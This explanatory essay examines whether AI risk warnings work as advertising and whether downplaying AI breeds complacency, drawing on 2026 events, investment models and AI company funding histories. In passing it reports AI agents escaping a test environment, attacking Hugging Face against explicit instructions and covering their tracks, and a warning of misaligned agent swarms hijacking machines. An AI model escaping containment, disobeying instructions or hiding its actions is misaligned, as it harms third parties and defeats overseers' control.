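# Warning About AI Without Promoting It: Evidence on Hype, Investment and Vigilance

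## What the dispute over AI warnings is about

People who build or study artificial intelligence often say in public that it is dangerous, and some say that it could kill everyone. Critics answer that such statements advertise the technology, because a machine that could end civilisation must be extraordinarily powerful, and investors and customers pay for power. People who say that AI is overrated are criticised too. Their critics say that if they persuade the public that AI is weak, people will be unprepared when it fails seriously.

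Both complaints are about the effects of what people say about AI. The *advertising charge* is that warnings increase investment in AI and use of AI. A warning is any public statement that AI is, or may soon be, dangerous. The *complacency charge* is that deflationary messages lower vigilance. A deflationary message is a statement that AI is less capable, less novel or slower to take effect than most people say. Vigilance is the attention and effort people put into noticing, preventing and preparing for AI failures.

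Serazio (2026) argues in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings about AI serve as advertising for it. He reasons that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and nothing sounds more powerful than a machine that could cause extinction. On this argument, a buyer who believes AI is that powerful will also trust it to handle office email.

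Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, comes close to making the complacency charge in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Earlier that year, AI agents built by OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Amodei wrote that people could easily dismiss the incident because it hurt nobody and did little economic damage, but that a more capable swarm with similar faults could have caused a catastrophe. He was worried about a habit of dismissing failures. The complacency charge is the stronger claim that deflationary messages encourage this habit.

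### Four steps from message to action

Each charge packs several claims together, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the rest.

| Step | Advertising charge | Complacency charge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message | The audience hears that AI may be dangerous | The audience hears that AI is overrated |
| Belief about capability | It comes to think AI more powerful than it had thought | It comes to think AI less powerful |
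| Belief about danger | Its fear of harm, or of new legal limits, stays too weak to cancel the attraction | It concludes that AI is less dangerous too |
| Action | Investors put in more money, and users adopt more | People check, prepare and demand less |

The charge that AI warnings act as advertising is weakest where it relies on beliefs about danger. A warning may persuade an investor both that AI is powerful and that governments will restrict it, and whether he buys depends on the balance of the two. An investor who thinks the warning is nonsense may still buy shares because he expects other people to be impressed.

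The complacency charge rests on a doubtful inference from "less powerful" to "less dangerous". A poor diagnostic program can hurt patients because a hospital thinks it is good. *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024) argues along these lines that overestimating a technology's capabilities raises the risk of exposing the public to harmful products. If so, playing down AI's capabilities could make people more vigilant, since those who expect errors look for them. This probably depends on the kind of failure, because doubting a chatbot's competence protects people well against its mistakes but does little to protect them against agents that are good at breaking into computers.

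The steps also feed back on each other. Thais describes technical development, media coverage, public perception and regulation as influencing one another in a cycle, which makes it hard to infer cause from the order of events. For example, Amodei gave the faster progress of AI since the summer as one of his two reasons for warning in September 2026, but that progress would attract investors even without his warning.

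### True messages can have these effects too

Neither charge is that the message is false. Serazio writes that the risks and the stock market rewards can both be real, and that the warning is part of the sale, "intentional or not". So three questions each require a different kind of evidence: whether a warning is accurate, whether the speaker means it, and what the audience does next.

Much of the public argument fails to keep these separate. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, defends the people who warn on three grounds: experts with no company behind them are just as worried, company leaders voiced the same fears before they had companies, and such a plot would be incredibly stupid. He points to a record of Amodei debating the risk from superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That is good evidence against the idea that the industry invented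 the danger to sell products. But a fear that Amodei has held since 2013 can still raise Anthropic's valuation in 2026. Only the third ground concerns effects, and it depends on how investors and customers respond.

The same goes for deflationary messages. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims made for AI, told readers in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that they need not worry about extinction by 2030. Even if he is right, a reader could come away less alert to the next break-in. Marcus tries to prevent this by saying in his subtitle that AI already causes harm and that there are many real risks, so the essay is also a warning.

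### Hype, criti-hype and two kinds of danger

*Hype* means claims or attention that raise expectations of a technology above what the evidence supports. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026) uses a similar definition from the philosopher Adriana Placani, "the misrepresentation and overinflation of AI capabilities and performance", and adds that news stories, keynote talks and social media posts help create the excitement they describe. By either definition, an accurate warning is not hype, even if it sells many subscriptions.

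What counts as hype changes with the technology. In 2023, it would have been hype to credit a chatbot with solving one of the Millennium Problems, a short list of famous open questions in mathematics. SMC Spain's *Artificial intelligence, its 'superpowers' and the doomsday narrative* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a solution to one of them in the weeks around the September warnings, when it also released its GPT-6 Astra model.

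Lee Vinsel, a historian of technology, coined the word *criti-hype* for criticism that condemns a technology while accepting and repeating inflated claims about it. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024), a paper on AI regulation, describes it as criticism that depends on the hype it attacks and adds to it. The paper's example is emotion AI, software that is supposed to read people's feelings. Early drafts of the European Union's AI Act concentrated on mass emotional manipulation, an imagined power of such software, until advocates drew attention to the harm it was doing in actual use. In this sense, an academic or activist with no profit motive can produce criti-hype by believing a technology's marketing.

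By 2026 some writers were using the word more narrowly. Jones (2026) applies it to the industry's exaggerated self-criticism in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, an article on the website of the British campaign group Pull the Plug. Whether the industry is exaggerating depends on disputed facts. Jones wrote that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. A month earlier, Amodei had reported that it was starting across the industry, including at his own company.

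The dispute involves two kinds of danger. *Existential risk* is the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. *Present harms* are harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fraud, false information and lost jobs. A common accusation is that talk of existential risk crowds out talk of present harms, so that a warning makes people more vigilant about extinction but less vigilant about present harms. Any claim that vigilance has risen or fallen therefore needs to specify the danger. Some events are hard to classify. For example, the attack on Hugging Face was a present harm because it had already happened, but it was also a small instance of the loss of control that people who worry about extinction have in mind.

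### Who speaks and who listens

Company executives have the most obvious stake in how a warning is received, because they sell the product and raise money on its prospects. This gives audiences a reason to discount what they say. But executives also know more than outsiders about what their unreleased systems can do, so their warnings are worth hearing.

Independent researchers lack that commercial interest. Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Critics can still say these researchers' warnings advertise AI, because an endorsement from someone with nothing to sell may well help a seller more than the seller's own claims.

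Campaigners want laws or public pressure but disagree about which danger to stress. Pull the Plug organises marches against AI companies, yet Jones argued on its site that exaggerated warnings leave people unsure what to believe. He thinks rogue AI poses serious risks and that hyperbole weakens warnings about them.

Journalists pass on what the other speakers say and choose how much of it to question. Jones complains that they repeat executives' percentages and seldom ask for evidence. Marcus complains that they too rarely separate an insider's observations from his guesses.

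Current and former employees don't fit well into this scheme. They know a company from the inside, but they may hold shares in it, or give up shares by leaving. Their warnings need to be considered separately from those of their bosses.

Ramón López de Mántaras, a Spanish AI researcher quoted by SMC Spain, named the three audiences when he said that describing AI in human terms exaggerates its scope "in the eyes of investors, customers and the general public". Investors can buy, sell or fund. Customers and other users can adopt a product, avoid it, or adopt it and check its output. The public votes, answers pollsters and puts pressure on governments. The same warning can affect these groups differently, leading a voter to want a moratorium, for example, and an investor to want shares.

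### September 2026

The dispute grew louder on 8 September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and "gambling with our lives". He told readers not to underestimate the technology, and said that people building it believed it could threaten human life by the end of the decade. Anticipating the charge that his warning was advertising, he also said it was not a "marketing stunt". The posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

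Other people at Anthropic backed Coxon. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on making AI systems behave as intended, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Opponents attacked Coxon's record, and some said he had worked at Anthropic for only a few weeks. Marcus, who disagreed with Coxon about extinction, called much of this character assassination and said Coxon had spent about three years at the two companies, mostly at OpenAI.

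Amodei published his essay on Saturday 12 September. He asked the industry to improve AI models more slowly, but said this did not mean halting training or technical progress. He proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, setting common limits among companies in democratic countries, and trying to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the outside evaluators. Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked machines. He also noted that people had accused Anthropic of hype before when it talked about risk.

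Two competitors agreed with Amodei the same day. Elon Musk, founder of the AI developer xAI, replied within hours, and Bates took the title of *'Dario is right'* (2026) from his reply. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, wrote that "we need to pace the frontier" and, like Amodei, promised to admit independent evaluators, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. In *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, Murphy (2026) described three chief executives of leading AI companies as publicly calling for a global slowdown, four days after a resignation that accused the industry of recklessness.

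Articles calling the warnings a sales pitch had already begun to appear. On the day Amodei's essay was published, Tenbarge's *I don’t believe AI will kill us all* (2026) described a billionaire campaign to profit from panic. Four days later, Richard Seymour argued in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that insiders who talk of extinction are demanding unprecedented investment and drawing attention away from the damage AI is already doing. Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* called the destruction of humanity a story that the AI industry had imposed.

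Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, made a somewhat different case on 17 September. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and described Anthropic as leading the race, preparing to sell shares to the public, and claiming a potential market of $30 trillion. He concluded that nobody should leave the pacing to Amodei. This argument is about power, and it holds even if Amodei's essay brought in no money.

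### Matching evidence to the steps

Past cases are most useful for showing what happened in the years after the headlines. Serazio notes that hundreds of billions of dollars of investment followed the March 2023 open letter whose signatories asked for a pause on giant AI experiments. The investment did come after the letter, but that does not establish that the letter attracted any of it.

Share prices are best for measuring investors' immediate reaction to a particular announcement. In an event study, researchers compare a share's return around the announcement with the return expected without it. Anthropic and OpenAI were still preparing their public offerings in September 2026, so researchers could study only listed companies connected to them. Statistical studies that pool many announcements are better for judging whether a reaction is typical, because a single day's price may reflect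 other news.

Counts of news coverage are the best evidence on the message itself. They can show how often reporters mention extinction, how often they mention present harms, and whether they challenge the speaker, which would test Jones's complaint. Experiments are the best evidence on the next two steps, the beliefs about capability and danger. When researchers randomly assign people to read a warning or some other text, a difference in what the groups then believe comes from the text. Surveys can't isolate causes in this way, but they are the best guide to how many people in a whole population hold a belief, and researchers can compare them with figures on use to see whether fear and adoption grow together.

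Vigilance is the hardest outcome to observe, because it has no market price and people who say they are worried may do nothing. The best evidence is behaviour, such as whether users check an answer before relying on it, or whether a company that has read about someone else's runaway agents then tests its own.

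## How a warning could raise or lower investment

In his 2021 essay *You're Doing It Wrong: Notes on Criticism and Technology Hype*, Lee Vinsel called criti-hype "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", a line Richard Seymour quotes in Jacobin. The related idea of "wishful worries", or "problems that it would be nice to have", helps explain why such criticism might suit the companies it criticises. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), who reviewed 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI, take the phrase and its definition from Brock. For example, a company whose chatbot still invents court cases would prefer to have a product so capable that the main difficulty was controlling it.

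### The sales-pitch argument

The writers who used this idea to criticize the AI industry in 2026 agree that warnings help the industry sell, but disagree about whether the people giving them intend this.

AI is extremely expensive and its business model is still speculative, so Serazio thinks the investment will pay off only if people adopt AI throughout their working and private lives. He thinks they will do that only if they believe it is extraordinarily good, and that extinction warnings help convince them. Neither his argument nor Seymour's requires anyone to be lying, and Seymour believes that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere.

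Engineers may say that a language model has the "goal" of predicting text correctly, meaning only that training pushed its errors towards zero. Seymour argues that people who fear an AI takeover treat this figure of speech as a real cause inside the machine, which can then produce further goals such as avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. If he is right, their warnings are hype because they credit the product with a power it lacks. But his objection has less force against the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because a system can do harm without an inner life. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, notes that those agents went online against explicit instructions and tried to cover their tracks.

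Other critics are more suspicious of the people giving the warnings. Marx (2026) argues in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* that stories of AI agents escaping generate press and impress potential investors, and that people should be wary of the industry's account of where its technology is heading. The law professor Ryan Calo made a milder version of this argument in the magazine Undark in 2023, after executives and scientists signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI. "Doomsaying is great marketing," he wrote, although he knew many of the signatories and thought most were genuinely worried.

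Warnings may also delay regulation of AI. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, an article for AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with American cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives decided to respond to evidence of smoking's harms by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies instead draw attention away from documented harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and towards threats that may come later, which makes the present harms look small and delays laws against them.

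Kayser-Bril's main example is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. In September 2023 she repeated the extinction warning in a speech and, seconds later, praised voluntary rules that American companies had designed. A few months later, by his account, she pushed to water down much of the AI Act. He doubts that executives planned any of this in a secret meeting, and thinks they more likely noticed that the extinction story worked.

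This is thin evidence that the warning caused the delay, because a politician can have many reasons to want a lighter law. It also depends on the claim that talk of extinction crowds out concern about present harms, which experimenters have tested directly. Critics who call warnings a sales pitch also need to explain why AI differs from older industries. Kayser-Bril says that even the nuclear industry always played down the danger of its reactors. Presumably its managers thought that admitting danger would cost them money.

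### When a speaker's motive matters

In *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky respond to the argument that AI warnings are a sales pitch. They say that executives' schemes have no bearing on how smart machines would behave. Whether talking about danger is profitable doesn't show whether the danger is real, so people have to study the technology to find out.

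Like Alexander, they point out that the warnings are older than the companies. They add that the companies routinely play the danger down. In 2015 Sam Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he left that threat out and listed others, such as disinformation and risks to privacy and cybersecurity.

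The reply is logically correct, but it is less helpful to someone who has to decide what to believe and can't study the technology directly. Soares and Yudkowsky concede that we can learn "a little" about how far to trust executives by asking whether they can raise money by talking about danger. How much we learn depends on where the evidence for a warning comes from. If it comes from a published argument or an attack that the victim can confirm, readers can check it and ignore the speaker's motive. But readers may have only the speaker's word for what an unreleased model did inside the company.

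Invented numbers can illustrate the effect. Suppose that an outsider gives a 20% chance that a company's secret model can do something alarming. The chief executive will say so 90% of the time if it's true. If it's false, an executive with nothing to gain will still say so 10% of the time, perhaps because he has misread a test. After hearing the claim from this executive, the outsider should raise his estimate to about 69%. But if the executive profits from alarm and would make the false claim 60% of the time, the outsider should raise his estimate only to about 27%.

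Altman's testimony suggests that an executive's bias can also go in the opposite direction. If he gains by reassuring legislators and impressing investors, the right correction for his bias depends on his audience.

Independent speakers help most when they have their own evidence. Phillips points to Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, who has warned of systemic risk to banks' infrastructure, and to Britain's AI Security Institute, a government agency that works on cyberattacks and catastrophic risks. Neither sells AI, and they support the claim that AI is dangerous in ways that matter to banks and governments. That claim is weaker than the claim that AI may cause extinction.

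### What a warning tells an investor

Investors may respond to sincere and insincere warnings alike, so a warning's sincerity doesn't settle whether it attracts money. Investors' response depends partly on two signals in the warning. The *capability signal* is the part that indicates how powerful the technology is, and the *restriction signal* is the part that makes limits on the technology seem more likely.

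Warnings about AI can also signal what it is capable of, which may explain why AI companies can talk about danger without hurting their business when cigarette makers couldn't. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport tries to show that the companies' behaviour is absurd by imagining Ford publishing a slick report that its pickup trucks might burst into flames, and adding that it can do nothing about this while "less cautious" car makers exist. But catching fire doesn't make a truck any better at carrying loads, whereas an AI system that breaks into a well-defended computer has shown a skill that customers will pay for.

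So only some warnings carry a strong capability signal. A warning that chatbots produce biased or false answers gives investors reason to think the product is worse than they had assumed. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about catastrophic risks. Some researchers worry that people will misuse AI to make biological weapons, for example, which wouldn't require an all-powerful machine.

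There is little evidence that the capability signal has affected investment. Bareis and colleagues write that alarmist claims bring the people who make them attention, political power and venture capital. They say this in their introduction, relying on earlier critics, and their review examined how scholars define AI and risk, not where investment went. Swoboda and colleagues examined the claim and found no evidence of causation. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while talk of existential risk was growing. But they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, and the faster pace of development then caused the worry. They are not neutral, since one of them, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter asking for a pause. Their explanation is still plausible, though it doesn't rule out a smaller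 effect from the warnings.

When a warning signals that restrictions may follow, it works against the speaker's commercial interest. Swoboda and colleagues call talk of future danger a risky strategy for AI companies because it would probably worry politicians and the public, leading to more regulation. Phillips describes a severe example, a bill planned by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar that would permanently ban the development of superintelligent AI, pause advanced research until the United States has a strict safety regime, and direct the government to seek international treaties. An investor who takes the warnings seriously has to consider that such a bill might pass.

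An investor also has to consider that a government might take over the company. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, think this is plausible if a private company builds AI powerful enough to transform the economy. In that case, a warning that convinces investors AI will be that powerful also gives them reason to see the company's profits as less secure.

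Kayser-Bril would say that a warning can lead investors to expect fewer restrictions instead of more, because a warning about the distant future makes laws on present products less likely. Both effects could happen at once. An investor would then expect fewer rules for the software on sale today and more for the systems of 2030, and his response would depend on which he was funding.

### A worked example

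Suppose an AI project pays its investors 1,000 if it works and nothing if it fails. It has a 10% chance of working. There is also a 10% chance that governments ban it, in which case it pays nothing. The project is worth 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 90.

Investors then read a warning, conclude that the technology is stronger than they had thought, and raise their estimate of the chance of success to 15%. If the chance of a ban stays at 10%, the project is now worth 135. But the warning may also make a ban more likely.

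| Chance of a ban after the warning | Value if the chance of success stays at 0.10 | Value if it rises to 0.15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90 | 135 |
| 25% | 75 | 112.50 |
| 40% | 60 | 90 |
| 55% | 45 | 67.50 |

The warning makes the project more valuable if the chance of a ban is below 40%, and less valuable if it is above 40%. In general, a warning raises a project's value when p × (1 − b) is higher after the warning than before, where p is the chance of success and b is the chance of a ban.

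The break-even point depends heavily on what investors believed beforehand. An investor who follows AI closely might raise his estimate of the chance of success only from 0.10 to 0.11, and for him the project loses value once the chance of a ban passes about 18%. So a warning is most likely to attract people who had underrated AI and to put off those who already thought it powerful. If so, the same warning could have attracted more investment in 2023 than in 2026.

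The effect of a warning also depends on how severe the restriction would be. If new rules would halve the payment instead of abolishing it, the warning adds value unless the chance of such rules exceeds about 73%. Amodei and Altman promised in September to admit outside evaluators, which would presumably cost investors far less than the ban that Sanders and Casar want.

The same arithmetic applies to Kayser-Bril's mechanism. If a warning leads governments to delay regulation, and the chance of a ban falls from 10% to 5%, the project's expected value rises from 90 to 95, even if no one thinks AI is more capable than before.

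Nobody knows these probabilities for a real company. A share price reflects only the combined effect of the two signals, so if the price does not change after a warning, investors may have ignored the warning or the signals may have cancelled out.

### Rivals and reputation

A warning can also raise investment by making people afraid to stay out. Calo observed that, in the near term, a business, a government agency or a teacher fears being left behind. He expected American policymakers to reason the same way about China and conclude that they must not lose by investing too little or regulating too much.

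This mechanism can work even when the project itself looks like a bad investment. Suppose a project would cost a company 100 and be worth 90. The company should decline, unless it expects a rival to take 30 of its existing profits if it doesn't build. Building is then worth 120, so it should go ahead. Every company in the industry may reason this way and end up spending more than any of them wanted to.

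Seymour thinks this is how people can build something they believe has a 10% chance of killing everyone. "The risk is the justification," he writes, because the builders expect less scrupulous people to build it if they don't. He notes that fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind. The argument works only if the listener believes that rivals will go ahead regardless. A warning that came with an enforceable agreement among companies and countries would weaken the argument, which is a reason to treat Amodei's call for common limits differently from a bare statement that AI is dangerous.

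The last mechanism is a reputation for responsibility. Soares and Yudkowsky suggest that chief executives may talk about risk to please worried researchers and lawmakers and to look like the "good guys". Such a reputation could help a company recruit staff, sell to cautious customers such as hospitals, and influence the rules. According to *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), talk of existential risk can also benefit companies by letting them appear to call for regulation while avoiding it for "lesser" technologies that pose no such risk.

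Reputation differs from the other mechanisms because much of its effect may be to move money between companies. If a bank buys from Anthropic instead of OpenAI because Anthropic seems more careful, total spending on AI doesn't change. Calo also thought companies could gain this reputation cheaply, because he expected "mitigating" extinction risk to amount to white papers, workshops and donations to sympathetic laboratories, which would cost a fraction of what it would take to repair the harms AI already does. If audiences notice this, they will give little credit for words alone and look for actions that an insincere company would find too expensive.

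### Why extinction may barely affect share prices

Someone might buy shares in a company even if he thinks its product could kill him, because refusing to buy them doesn't protect him. One investor's money makes almost no difference to whether the catastrophe happens, and he suffers it whether or not he invests.

Suppose that next year an AI share will pay 120 and a supermarket share 110 if humanity survives, and that both will pay nothing if it doesn't. A 10% chance of extinction lowers the expected payments by a tenth, to 108 and 99, so the AI share is still the better buy. Chow and colleagues make the same point about shares and bonds. An ordinary disaster, such as a depression, hurts shares more than government bonds, so investors demand a higher return for holding shares. Extinction would make the return on both −100%, so the risk of it gives investors no reason to prefer either.

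They argue that the fear should appear in interest rates instead. People who doubt that they will be alive in twenty years have less reason to save, and when savings are scarce, borrowers have to pay higher interest. In the model from *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), extinction risk also always makes people more impatient to consume. Chow and colleagues cite some evidence that people behave this way. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi raised life expectancy, people saved more. People who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. So a warning of extinction that the public believed might reduce investment in everything, including AI.

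The supermarket example does not account for the risk that AI powerful enough to make AI shares pay best might also kill everyone. Chow and colleagues point out that AI companies can earn high profits from transformative AI only if it is aligned, meaning that it does what people want. Someone who is sure that such AI would be fatal should therefore leave those profits out when valuing AI companies, while someone who puts the danger at a few per cent should reduce them only slightly.

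Chow and colleagues conclude that the overall effect of transformative AI on share prices is ambiguous. Even good news about growth has mixed effects, because it raises future profits but also raises the interest rate investors use to convert those profits into today's price.

The economist Tyler Cowen's blog post *Mistakes in financial economics* (Marginal Revolution, 2026) disputes the claim that betting on falling prices would be pointless for someone who expects catastrophe. Cowen thinks most bad scenarios pass through stages of great alarm well before everyone dies. A worried person could spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which gain value when share prices fall, and cash them in during one of those stages. He says few worriers do this.

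His argument applies to disasters that arrive gradually and leave the financial system working, but not to sudden ones. It does show that investors can care about danger without pricing in extinction itself, because they would survive smaller disasters and lose money from them and from the laws that follow.

### AI shares as insurance

Fear can also push share prices up directly. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models people buying AI shares to insure themselves against being displaced by AI. In the model, a singularity is a sudden jump in AI productivity that makes the economy richer but takes income away from the typical household.

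Andrew Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, had AI agents write most of the paper. He gave them a page and a half of outline and 25 tests. The agents, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, planned, drafted and checked the paper in a loop. Chen chose the best of five drafts and ran the loop until he was satisfied, although some tests still failed. He corrected a few errors himself. He also wrote the preface, where he admits that one of the paper's three main propositions is incorrect as written. The pricing result is a separate proposition, and its logic is easy to follow.

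The household can buy shares in listed companies, but not founders' stakes or shares in companies that are private or don't exist yet. Those belong to a separate group of AI owners. In the main calculation, a singularity raises total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household's consumption falls by a quarter (0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75).

Listed AI companies' share of all dividends rises from 15% to 32% after a singularity. Because the economy also grows by half, their dividends rise to 3.2 times their previous level, while other companies' dividends grow by only a fifth. AI shares therefore pay out most when the household is poorer and needs the money most, as fire insurance does. At the model's assumed level of caution, an extra dollar is worth about three times as much to the household after the singularity as before (0.75 to the power of −4, or 3.16).

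The household will therefore pay more for a dollar of AI dividends than for a dollar of other dividends. The table gives the price of a share divided by its yearly dividend for several combinations from Chen's calculations.

| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that a singularity causes extinction | Other shares | AI shares | AI shares relative to others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 0% | 9.8 | 10.4 | 1.1 |
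| 0.5% | 0% | 11.1 | 15.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.5% | 5% | 11.0 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| 1.0% | 0% | 13.3 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
| 1.0% | 20% | 12.0 | 20.5 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a singularity is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as other shares relative to their dividends. The risk of extinction narrows this gap, because AI shares held as insurance against a singularity are worthless to investors who don't survive it.

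In Chen's model, even a frightening warning can raise the price of AI shares. If a warning led investors to double their estimate of the yearly chance of a singularity from 0.5% to 1%, and to raise their estimate of the chance that a singularity causes extinction from 5% to 20%, the price would still rise from 15.0 to 20.5 times dividends. A warning about lost jobs that left out extinction, the subject the critics concentrate on, would raise the price further.

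These figures depend on the model's inputs, and Chen doesn't test whether investors think this way. According to the paper, the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. This fits the theory, but growing profits explain part of the difference. The insurance motive should weaken as more AI companies list their shares, because most of the extra price comes from the household's inability to buy shares in the rest of the industry.

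The incorrect proposition is that a sufficiently cautious household may choose to block AI development even when the winners would gain more than everyone else would lose, because it cannot insure against being among the losers. Chen says this holds once extinction risk is removed from that part of the model. If so, the same fear could lead one person to buy AI shares and another to demand a ban, or lead one person to do both.

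## Past warnings and what followed them

The strongest evidence that warnings helped to build the AI industry comes from the years before it had much to advertise. In February 2023 Sam Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most intellectual work. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped the London company DeepMind raise money when few investors took the idea seriously, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI. Farrell (2025) writes in *The Same Old Fantasies Behind AI and New Technology* that Altman thinks Yudkowsky deserves a Nobel Prize. Yudkowsky expects AGI to kill everyone, so Altman may have been teasing him, but other records support part of what he said.

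### DeepMind and OpenAI

Yudkowsky hosted an annual AI conference funded by the investor Peter Thiel. According to LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, Demis Hassabis met Thiel there and won his backing for DeepMind. Business Insider reports that Hassabis had prepared for a year and, because he knew that Thiel loved chess, talked to him about the different strengths of the bishop and the knight. Thiel agreed to meet him and his co-founders the next day and went on to put in about $2.25 million, DeepMind's first significant investment.

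A conference run by someone who feared AI brought the founder and the investor together, but nothing in this account suggests that Thiel invested because he was afraid. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who worries about extinction, is a better example of a frightened investor. But he missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind, according to his comment correcting the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*. LittleSis also lists Horizons Ventures, an ordinary venture capital firm, among the owners.

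DeepMind might have struggled to find its first funding elsewhere in 2010. But by 2013 big companies wanted researchers like DeepMind's anyway. A neural network had won a major image-recognition contest in 2012, and Google paid a reported $44 million for its builders' three-person company. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for more than $400 million.

Fear's part in the founding of OpenAI is clearer, because the founders discussed it in emails that later became public. On 25 May 2015 Altman told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, and that "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a version of the email in which he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" that would belong to the world through a nonprofit but pay its staff like a start-up. Musk feared DeepMind, which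 Google owned by then, and wrote in 2016 that it was causing him "extreme mental stress", according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*. In another email, which OpenAI published, Altman planned bylaws requiring the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity.

These emails are better evidence than a speech because the writers were not addressing customers. In them, two people who believed a warning concluded that they should build the technology themselves. Musk later used the same reasoning to argue for money. Fortune (2024) reported that he tried to make OpenAI part of Tesla, which he wrote was the only path that could "even hope to hold a candle to Google".

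Nate Soares and Yudkowsky, who gave the warning, write on the If Anyone Builds It website that they spoke to Altman and Musk before the two co-founded OpenAI, and told them that starting it seemed foolish and likely to increase the danger. They also spoke to Dario Amodei before he joined OpenAI, and advised him against his push to make AI systems ever larger. This is their own recollection, but it fits what Yudkowsky was saying in public. If it is accurate, Altman and Musk accepted the claim that AI was dangerous but ignored the advice against starting OpenAI.

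OpenAI says that its nonprofit raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. That was a small sum for a technology company, and the donors could not expect a financial return. Without OpenAI, many of its researchers would probably have worked on AI at Google, where other researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models. But Google was slow to let the public use its chatbots, so OpenAI may have brought the commercial boom forward by years, though this cannot be tested.

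### GPT-2 and Anthropic

OpenAI's handling of GPT-2 is the case that critics most often cite as marketing. When the company announced the text-writing model in February 2019, it published only a small version and held back the full one, saying that people might use it for fake news, impersonation and spam. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far. By August two recent graduates had released their own copy, using about $50,000 worth of computing. Headlines about an AI too dangerous to release gave OpenAI far more attention than a research paper usually gets, and in July Microsoft invested $1 billion in the company.

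The timing is consistent with the charge of advertising, but an email released in the US government's antitrust case against Google gives a different reason for Microsoft's interest. In June 2019, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told his superiors he was very worried about Google's lead in training large AI models. He wrote that Microsoft was years behind its competitors, and that he had begun to take their work seriously when they built language models Microsoft couldn't easily copy. GPT-2 may have contributed to this impression. If so, it was because GPT-2 was a good language model, which a full release in February would have shown at least as well.

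OpenAI could hardly have explained why GPT-2 was dangerous without revealing how capable it was. The same difficulty arose in 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview.

Amodei co-wrote the GPT-2 paper. He and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly because they disagreed with its leaders about safety, and founded Anthropic in 2021. Fear of AI and investment in it are most closely linked in Anthropic's early funding. Tallinn led the first round, of $124 million. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the second, of $580 million, in April 2022. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* names Bankman-Fried and Musk as two of the biggest proponents of the idea of an AI apocalypse.

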